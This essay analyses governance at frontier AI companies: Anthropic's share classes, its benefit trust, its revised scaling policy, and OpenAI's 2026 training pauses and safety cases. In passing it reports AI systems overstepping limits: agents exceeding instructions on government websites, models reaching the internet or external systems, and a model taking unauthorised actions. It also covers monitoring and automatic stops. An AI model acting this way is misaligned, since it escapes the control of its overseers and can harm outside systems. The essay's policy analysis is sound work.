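Anthropic now has five classes of stock. Three of them carry votes but no claim on the company's profits:

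| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including for the other directors | No |
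| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Seven founders vote their Class F share as a group: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic also regards Ben Mann as a co-founder but left him out of the group, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). While all seven remain, any four who agree control the vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which lets ordinary shareholders decide.

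The seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes even if Anthropic issues more stock or they give some of theirs away. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and they will own about 2 percent if they all keep their pledges to donate 80 percent of their equity. Anthropic tells Class A investors in the prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

Investors also lost a seat on the board. Before the listing, some of them elected Razavi to represent them. Now the trust and the founders can elect every director between them.

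The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Hostile shareholders would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors that shareholders elect.

### Who can end the trust

Under the charter in force in early October, shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. The charter gave them no way to bypass the trustees, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes one that lets a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe".

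Earlier reports put the required majority at 85 percent. Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's rules as of 22 October, four days before it filed its prospectus publicly. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the description of the Class E stock, since Anthropic might want a separate staff vote on a limited matter such as ending the trust. But this is one reader's interpretation, and the wording of the current trust agreement would confirm or refute it.

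If the 85 percent rule still applies and counts general votes, the founders need about 70 percent of the Class A votes to meet it. Their special share supplies 50.1 points, and the other 34.9 must come from the 49.9 points that Class A shareholders hold. Without the special share, everyone else together can reach only 49.9 percent.

| | Under an 85% rule | On Mowshowitz's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Can the founders end the trust alone? | Not with the special share alone | No |
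| Whose help do they need? | About 70% of Class A votes | The employees |
| Can outside investors end it without the founders? | No | No |

Under either rule, the founders can veto ending the trust. To end it themselves, they must persuade either investors or their own staff, depending on the rule.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. The prospectus describes the aim as keeping "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission took control of the share, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose. But the earlier court decision on public benefit corporations showed that directors can satisfy such a duty quite easily.

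### If the trustees want a pause and the founders do not

Suppose the trustees have seen evidence of danger in a new model and want Anthropic to stop training it for three months. The founders think a rival would simply take the lead. The trustees can start by seeking support for a pause from the four directors they elected. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive to stop. If he refuses, the board can replace him.

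The four directors might disagree with the trustees, because the law lets directors use their own judgement in balancing profit and mission. The trustees can't give them orders, but can replace them.

| Who acts | Whom they can replace | What they need | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees | The four directors they elect | A decision among themselves | Days, plus a search for successors |
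| The board | The chief executive | A majority of directors | A day or two |
| The founders | The other three directors | Agreement by at least four of the seven | Days or weeks |
| Founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trustees, by ending or changing the trust | Votes by both groups | Weeks |

Finding successors may take the trustees longer than any other step. They left Kreps's seat open for months, and few qualified people would want to join a board in the middle of a fight with the founders. The trustees could act much faster if they had a list of willing candidates before a disagreement began.

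The founders can't reverse the board's decision through the three directors they elect, who are already in the minority. Their 50.1 percent doesn't help directly either, because shareholders vote on directors and proposals but don't run the company. The founders would have to end the trust, persuade some of its directors, or threaten to leave with the staff, as Altman's supporters did. A shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks because the company has to give notice and explain the proposal, so a two-week pause might end before the vote, but a three-month pause would not.

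If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have a vote that could achieve what OpenAI's staff achieved by threatening to resign. They could also use it to protect the trustees, an option OpenAI's employees never had. Staff who feared the new model could preserve the trust just by refusing to vote with the founders, though they would be voting as shareholders, many with millions of dollars at stake.

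### Who can go to court

A trust set up to serve a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for breaking its rules, so someone else needs that right. The trust's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the agreement, and so could shareholder groups that had held enough of its stock for long enough. The reported minimum is 10 percent, held for one year.

Ten percent of Anthropic was worth roughly $140 billion at the listing price. Amazon and Google together own more than twice that, so they could meet the requirement jointly, and one of them might meet it alone. The seven founders' combined holding is close to 10 percent. Someone who first bought shares at the listing could not count towards the total until November 2027. Members of the public and Anthropic's safety staff could not enforce the agreement unless they belonged to a large enough group of shareholders.

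Most of the people with this right would therefore lose money from a pause. They could sue trustees who exceeded their powers, but they have little reason to sue trustees who did nothing about an obvious danger. A suit claiming that trustees exceeded their powers might fail, because a trustee who replaced a director over a safety dispute would be using the trust's central power for its stated purpose.

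Delaware allows any shareholder to ask its business court to decide quickly who a company's valid directors are. Anthropic's trust is a shareholder, so the trustees could bring such a case if the company refused to recognise a director they had elected. The court would not rule on whether a model was too dangerous to train.

### What the trustees have done

The trustees' best-documented actions are appointments. In 2026 they appointed Narasimhan to the board and elected new trustees. They also wrote a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its mission. They have a role in approving some of Anthropic's risk reports.

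The trustees reportedly also advised Anthropic on the limited rollout of its Mythos model. A limited rollout is a partial pause, because the company withholds the model from most customers. If the report is right, the executives consulted the trustees about a decision that cost the company money. But the advice did not bind the executives, who might have limited the rollout anyway. To judge the trustees' influence, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic had planned before it heard from them.

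Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but no public record shows that the trustees have ever removed a director or forced a pause against the founders' wishes. The two groups may agree about risk, or either may give way before a disagreement becomes public.

### Fried and Reiter's argument against guardians

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, study "self-appointed mission guardians", people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. These guardians may do too little, as most critics of such arrangements fear, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much.

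They argue that a company that appoints such guardians believes that it should serve society as well as its investors, and that the guardians can be trusted to do this but directors chosen by investors can't. But the guardians are "agents without principals". Nobody can dismiss them for getting the mission wrong, and a company can't design pay that rewards them for serving it well because "benefit humanity", unlike profit, has no agreed measure.

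The usual criticism of trustees is that they will give in to investors, business partners, founders and employees paid in stock. Anthropic's finances support this criticism, though less simply than before the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it may not need investors' approval for new funds for some time. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. The share proceeds and the $131 billion Anthropic already had would together cover less than a third of that. Trustees who wanted a long pause would have to consider how the company would pay for the rest.

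Fried and Reiter worry about "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They accept that harm to investors alone doesn't prove failure, because the arrangement may be working as intended if the mission benefits. They think that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had guardians whose missions conflicted sharply with their investors' interests. Patagonia and Bosch are not comparable because they have no outside investors, and the aims of the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk fit well with those of the company's investors.

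When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board for the subsidiary. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the board and could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Unilever ran operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years.

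In July 2021 the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Opponents boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and an activist investor intervened. The dispute also led to lawsuits in the United States and Israel. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

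The directors wanted to end sales that they considered contrary to the social mission. Instead, in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. Before the dispute, the licensee needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew. The directors lost that veto because they tried to use it. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company.

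Fried and Reiter's second case is the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman. It nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later founded companies that could compete with OpenAI. The board wanted AI to develop safely, but it had helped to produce more competition, and its chief executive was harder to challenge.

Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because investors could remove its trustees. They call these trustees "partly insulated" and the directors of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's "fully insulated". The possibility of removal limits the damage that trustees can do to investors and to their own cause, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little.

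Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians, so regulators should not rely on companies to appoint them voluntarily. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies help much, because companies without them will take the opportunities the others give up. This is the low pause effectiveness that Executive B had in mind. They do not claim to know whether OpenAI's current guardians are good or bad for society.

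### How far three cases can carry the argument

Two failures in two cases are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. If 22 percent of companies with fully insulated guardians eventually suffered a disaster of this kind, two companies picked at random would both suffer one about 5 percent of the time. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent.

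The evidence that guardians are safer when shareholders can remove them is even weaker. It comes from one company, Anthropic, whose trust has existed only since 2023 and whose shareholders have never used their power to override it. Ben & Jerry's also had no visible crisis in 2003, three years after its sale to Unilever, even though its board was fully insulated from removal.

The two failures also differ from a dispute over AI safety. Much of the damage to Unilever came from customers and governments who objected to the directors' position on a divisive political question. A board that delayed a dangerous model might lose business to a rival, but states seem unlikely to sell their shares in protest. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That is a reason to compare his account with others, though it doesn't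 make his argument wrong.

The lesson of OpenAI's case also depends on why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter write that the directors "apparently" acted at least in part because they believed the safety mission required it. WilmerHale's review and most of the later testimony point to a breakdown in trust instead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes the precise dynamics as still contested three years later. An ordinary board accountable to investors may also dismiss a chief executive it doesn't believe, so if distrust was the reason, the case provides little evidence about the danger of giving directors a mission.

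Part of the argument holds despite this objection. Directors who answered to investors would probably have warned Microsoft and considered the share sale before they acted, and they would have had a strong reason to back down sooner. OpenAI's directors could ignore investors whatever their complaint about Altman, and that freedom made the crisis more dangerous even if safety concerns did not cause it.

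The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission is less convincing. OpenAI now has a safety committee that has formally requested delays. Researchers, including Anthropic's founders, had also left OpenAI to start a competitor before 2023. Nobody can say with confidence whether the directors' actions made AI development more or less careful.

### Whether removable trustees can be more cautious

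One objection to Fried and Reiter's solution is that the people who can remove the trustees may tolerate more risk than the trustees do. Suppose the trustees would pause development at a risk of 2 percent and the people who can remove them would pause only at 10 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, the trustees order a pause, they are removed, and development continues. The company's real threshold is then 10 percent, the same as it would be without trustees.

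The objection assumes that removal is free. In practice, removing the trustees would take time, attract publicity and perhaps drive away staff and customers. Call this cost K. From the founders' point of view, a pause costs C and prevents an expected harm of p × e × L, so they gain by removing the trustees only if

C − p × e × L > K

The pause therefore survives when the risk is at least

p = (C − K) / (e × L)

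Take Executive B's figures for the founders, with a pause that costs 10, a loss of 1,000 and a pause effectiveness of 0.1:

| Cost of removing the trustees (K) | Lowest risk at which the pause survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 8 | 2% |

At a risk of 5 percent, the founders see a pause as a net loss of 5, so they would remove the trustees to avoid it if removal meant a loss of 3, but not if it meant a loss of 8. Trustees can therefore be more cautious than the people who can remove them, as long as removing them would involve a large enough loss. They have the most freedom over short pauses, because C is small and the pause may end before anyone can organise a vote. They have the least freedom over a long pause by Anthropic alone, because C would be very large.

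Trustees may also be able to persuade the founders not to remove them, either by showing them new evidence or by convincing them that a pause would do more good than the founders think. This depends on what the trustees know, so their limited experience of AI safety matters here as much as their legal powers.

### Who holds the kill switch now

In a paper dated 3 May 2026, Fried and Reiter praised an arrangement in which investors could remove the trustees. Fortune (2026) reported on the paper on 1 June, the day Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing. The prospectus describing the founders' special share became public only in October. Outside investors now appear unable to remove the trustees unless the founders agree.

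The praise is partly justified when it comes to outside investors, whom Anthropic's staff could protect quite well. If trustees tried to do something that would destroy the company, the founders and employees would have the votes to stop them and strong financial reasons to do so. Fried and Reiter cite a legal article that calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders", because they may care more about profit than about the mission.

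They would offer no protection if the founders and the trustees both wanted a long pause. Investors cannot remove either group. The founders also resemble the guardians that Fried and Reiter warn about, since no investor chose them and Anthropic justifies their power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike the trustees, the founders would lose a great deal of money in a collapse.

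The new structure looks worse for anyone who wants the trust to restrain the company's leaders. Investors with the power to end the trust could threaten the trustees' independence, but they did not run the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, the people who can now end it include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check. The main obstacle to ending it would be the employees, who work for those executives.

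The balance will shift if most founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share lapses, since it will still choose most of the directors. The trustees might then have the authority to insist on a much lower risk threshold than the founders would. This change could be decades away, but the founders worry about risks in the next few years.

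## Thresholds written down in advance, and who may order a stop

A company can settle part of a dispute over pausing in advance by writing down in its safety framework when it would stop and who decides. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

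### Why decide before the evidence arrives

Suppose Executive A sets the earlier threshold of 2 percent at the start of a project, when a pause would cost 10. By the week of the launch, the company has promised the model to customers and reserved the computing power to run it. A pause would now cost 40, so A's threshold has risen to 8 percent. If tests then indicate a 5 percent risk, A continues, although A would have stopped at that figure a few months earlier.

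The higher cost is real, so whether the earlier threshold is better depends on why the cost rose. If part of the 40 is A's own bonus, the company should ignore that part. If the increase comes from promises to customers, a company that expected to obey its own rule would have promised less, and the cost would have stayed closer to 10. But if the cost rose because a rival caught up, A has learned something the rule didn't allow for, and obeying the rule could be a mistake.

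Stelling and colleagues also argue that without a written limit, outsiders can't examine how much risk a company accepts or notice when it rises. They want companies to match each warning sign with a required strength of safeguards, and to commit to pausing if their safeguards fall short. Few frameworks came close to this in 2025. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause.

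A written rule restrains a company only if breaking or rewriting it has consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so embarrassment is probably the stronger deterrent. A promise to "consider" something is hard to break, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

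### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all start from capability thresholds but differ in what follows. In this comparison, a "safety case" means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A very capable model, but only in certain competitive situations | A model that reaches the "Critical" level before stronger safeguards are ready | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" without an adequate safety case |
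| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | A governance body inside the company |
| Who can override | The board and the trust, if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |
| If rivals go ahead | The duty to delay may not apply | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Google DeepMind may not follow its own framework |

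OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the strictest of the three on stopping development. It commits the company to pausing work on a model at the Critical level while it develops further safeguards, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. But OpenAI may adjust its standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI has promised to make any such change cautiously.

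OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company complies with the law in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls its older framework the "foundation" of its approach. The newer one covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Google DeepMind's rule mainly concerns release. A governance body must accept the safety case before the company launches a model that has reached one of the critical levels. In 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. It has written that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections. Stelling and colleagues found that at most companies it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

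All three companies therefore leave themselves a way to continue if competitors are less careful. Each exception makes sense for a company that believes pausing alone would achieve little. But if every company sets its standards by its rivals', they can all become less strict without any of them deciding that more danger is acceptable.

### When Anthropic has promised to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer of a dangerous model make a strong argument that the model won't lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't promise that Anthropic will meet that standard unilaterally.

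Anthropic does promise to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

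Under the cost–loss rule, a pause costs less when the company has a long lead, and removes more of the risk when rivals are careful too. Anthropic has thus committed to pausing in the cases where a pause is easiest to justify. It has made no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the situation its executives say they fear, though it writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

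The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is probably one of the causes.

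Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with "effective scaleup", a measure that multiplies growth in computing power by improvements in efficiency. If the normal rate is a ninefold increase a year, twice that rate is two ninefold increases in one year, or 81-fold. If obstacles would have slowed progress to threefold a year and AI tools restore it to ninefold, the tools have doubled the rate, since two threefold increases make a ninefold increase. But the overall rate is no higher than before, so the model has not crossed the threshold.

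Anthropic says it revised the threshold in July to detect progress that reinforces itself and keeps accelerating. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend may continue. The distinction is reasonable, but it means AI could do half the work of advancing the field without crossing the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore also propose moving it, although Anthropic publishes each change with an explanation.

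### Anthropic's sign-off chain

Anthropic's experts draft each risk report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for development and release can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ordinarily, neither body has to approve the decision.

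Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that going ahead adds little danger because other developers' systems pose the same danger anyway. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

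Executive B's reasoning would trigger this rule. B thinks a pause would remove only a tenth of the 5 percent risk, so going ahead adds half a percentage point. A chief executive who reasoned this way couldn't act on it without the trust. The rule suits this argument because an executive's belief about what rivals would do is hard to check and easy to bias towards the answer the executive wants.

It is hard to decide when the argument plays a "major role". The policy doesn't say who makes that judgement, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting the policy. One of the two people who might need approval would therefore probably decide whether they need it. They can also avoid the vote by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms. METR agreed with that conclusion in Anthropic's August report but didn't think the report had established it, so the two could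 judge the risk too optimistically.

Timing also weakens the rule. The board and trust approve risk reports, but Anthropic can release several models between reports. It publishes a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require the trust to approve that analysis. Under changes Anthropic made in April 2026, the trustees can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

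### How the commitment to stop changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an early description of the system that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

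The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was already more flexible. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the policy called for the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could do so by pausing, or perhaps with temporary safeguards. The company still had to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did.

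Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that requirement. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Executives can now consider how much risk would remain after a pause, whereas the old policy in effect required them to act as if a pause would remove all of it.

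Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy had design flaws, and that commitments that seemed to bind the company to stop unilaterally were distorting its incentives and planning. He preferred a public list of ambitious but achievable safety goals, which he thought would still push different parts of the company to do difficult work. He denied that the company was reacting to a high risk of catastrophe from its current models.

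One such distortion affects the people who test models. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, so anyone with an interest in continuing had a reason to want a different result. GovAI notes that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Testers might feel the pressure even if nobody instructed them, for example if colleagues asked for one more analysis after every worrying result but never after a reassuring one.

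The pressure would matter most when the evidence was unclear, as it was that month. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This doesn't show that anybody understated the model's abilities. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wouldn't have to rely on that judgement alone.

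The new policy should reduce this pressure, because the company no longer has to stop when a tester reports a crossed threshold. But it does so by making the threshold matter less. Some pressure remains, because if a model is "highly capable", the company must delay in two situations and may have to undergo an outside review.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as an improvement that reinforced what had worked and added new measures for transparency and accountability. These measures include the regular risk reports, which gave METR much of what it criticised.

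Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the revised policy as a retreat. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily take the policy as a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

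Some Anthropic employees also seem to have believed that the policy bound the company. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls staff telling him so more than a dozen times. This is only one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, people may have joined Anthropic, or defended it to others, because of a commitment that management considered open to revision.

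In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, said he didn't feel betrayed because he had never believed in the policy. Another reader asked for evidence that he had called it empty in advance. His criticism differs from Mowshowitz's. If the old policy was always empty, Anthropic gave up only a misleading impression in February, but if it was a real constraint, Anthropic removed it before having to stop.

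The timing can support either side. If Anthropic had kept the old commitment until it was about to force a pause that the company thought harmful, changing it would have looked much worse, because nobody could have told an honest change of mind from an excuse. By acting early, Anthropic made its reasons easier to believe, but it also gave up the chance that rivals would follow its example or that it would finish the safeguards in time.

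In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Critics wanted a rule that would require a pause even when executives didn't want one, and nobody had seriously doubted that the company could choose to pause.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's written threshold had its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The same week, OpenAI staff told a security conference that they were slowing testing while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

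On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework that contained the Critical threshold, and that most of this framework dated from 2023. OpenAI wrote it for hypothetical models, so it probably did need updating once a real model came close to the threshold. But outsiders can't yet tell whether the new version will be stricter.

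By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The release is consistent with a rule that requires a pause only until the safeguards are ready, and OpenAI itself judged that they were.

The second pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents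 probed US government sites*). It expected to have to pause again.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Evidence | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra was at the Critical level | A research model's limited access to the internet |
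| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays" to research, no figure | A competitive cost, no figure |
| Who ordered it | OpenAI has named nobody | No name in public reports |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Who approved the restart | OpenAI has named nobody | No name in public reports |

Several people spoke for OpenAI about these decisions. Pachocki briefed reporters in August. Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the people who explained the pauses didn't necessarily order them. If Altman did, his threshold is lower than many critics assume. If safety staff or the Safety and Security Committee insisted on the pauses, that suggests somebody can overrule him. OpenAI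 could settle the question by naming who ordered them.

OpenAI has also given little information about what it lost through the pauses. Even if both had stopped all training, the interruption would have totaled 25 days, about 7 percent of a year. ChatGPT and the company's service for developers kept running during the September pause, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026), so the loss fell on research and future products. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI will replace the affected training run with a new one that includes more work on alignment. The company therefore loses whatever it spent on the old run. The monitoring it introduced in August uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

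Only the August pause involved a written capability threshold, and even then OpenAI was also reacting to an attack. The September pause and an earlier one that summer were responses to observed behaviour. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how employees with limited access to a model for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to design better tests. Beaumont reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI delayed in September, had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions.

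Incidents may work better than capability thresholds as triggers for a stop because they are harder to dispute. Colleagues can debate for weeks whether a model could attack a well-protected system, but they can't easily deny that it has reached the internet. But the company then stops only after something has gone wrong. That was tolerable in September, when the harm was small, but it would not be if the first incident were irreversible.

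Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need a similar pause, because its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. It later took some comparable steps after its own models reached external systems during tests. According to Beijing Business Today, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

### Stops that need no executive

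OpenAI has since made it possible to stop some work without asking its leaders. Before the attack on Hugging Face, employees who noticed suspicious activity saw no need to stop the test. Under its August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

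This reverses the burden of proof. Employees no longer have to show that the danger is real before stopping a run, so a junior researcher has less to fear from being wrong. A false alarm loses a few hours of training, while a missed breach could lead to another attack. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm, a breach would do 1,000, and stopping at once would prevent half of the breach's harm. Employees should then stop whenever they think the chance of a real breach is above 0.2 percent.

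By November, OpenAI had a system that automatically stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When a person orders a halt, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

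An automatic stop enforces a threshold before anyone can reconsider it under pressure. But it covers only dangers that a monitor can detect, and it stops only one job at a time. Somebody still has to decide whether to restart the job, and whether an incident is serious enough to stop all similar work.

### Safety cases

In late September 2026, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed reversing the burden of proof for training as a whole. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer could argue that the model can't cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

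The effect is greatest when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company has a threshold of 2 percent, and its testers can only place the risk between 1 and 8 percent. Training continues if the company requires someone to show that the risk is above 2 percent before it stops, but training stops if the company requires someone to show that the risk is below 2 percent before it continues. Safety staff and executives could agree on the threshold and every test result and still disagree about which rule to apply.

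OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. A weak standard would allow almost anything, but a demanding one might stop frontier training for years, and executives who expect rivals to continue would be unlikely to accept that. The outcome depends on who judges the arguments, and a company that both writes and approves its own safety case can quite easily convince itself that the case is sound.

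On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported a plan to apply the idea across the industry. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. If all the leading companies took part, pausing would no longer let a rival take the lead, which removes the main reason for the exceptions in the three frameworks. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

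### Paying for a 90-day delay in advance

A company that can't afford to stop is unlikely to obey its own threshold. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash, forecasts to investors and employees' pay. Sharma, who advises on international AI standards, treats the 90 days as a stress test rather than a recommended length.

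He also wants companies to write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to put their name and reasons on record before the release. With such a record, OpenAI's directors, at least, would have had answers to most of the open questions about the company's two pauses.

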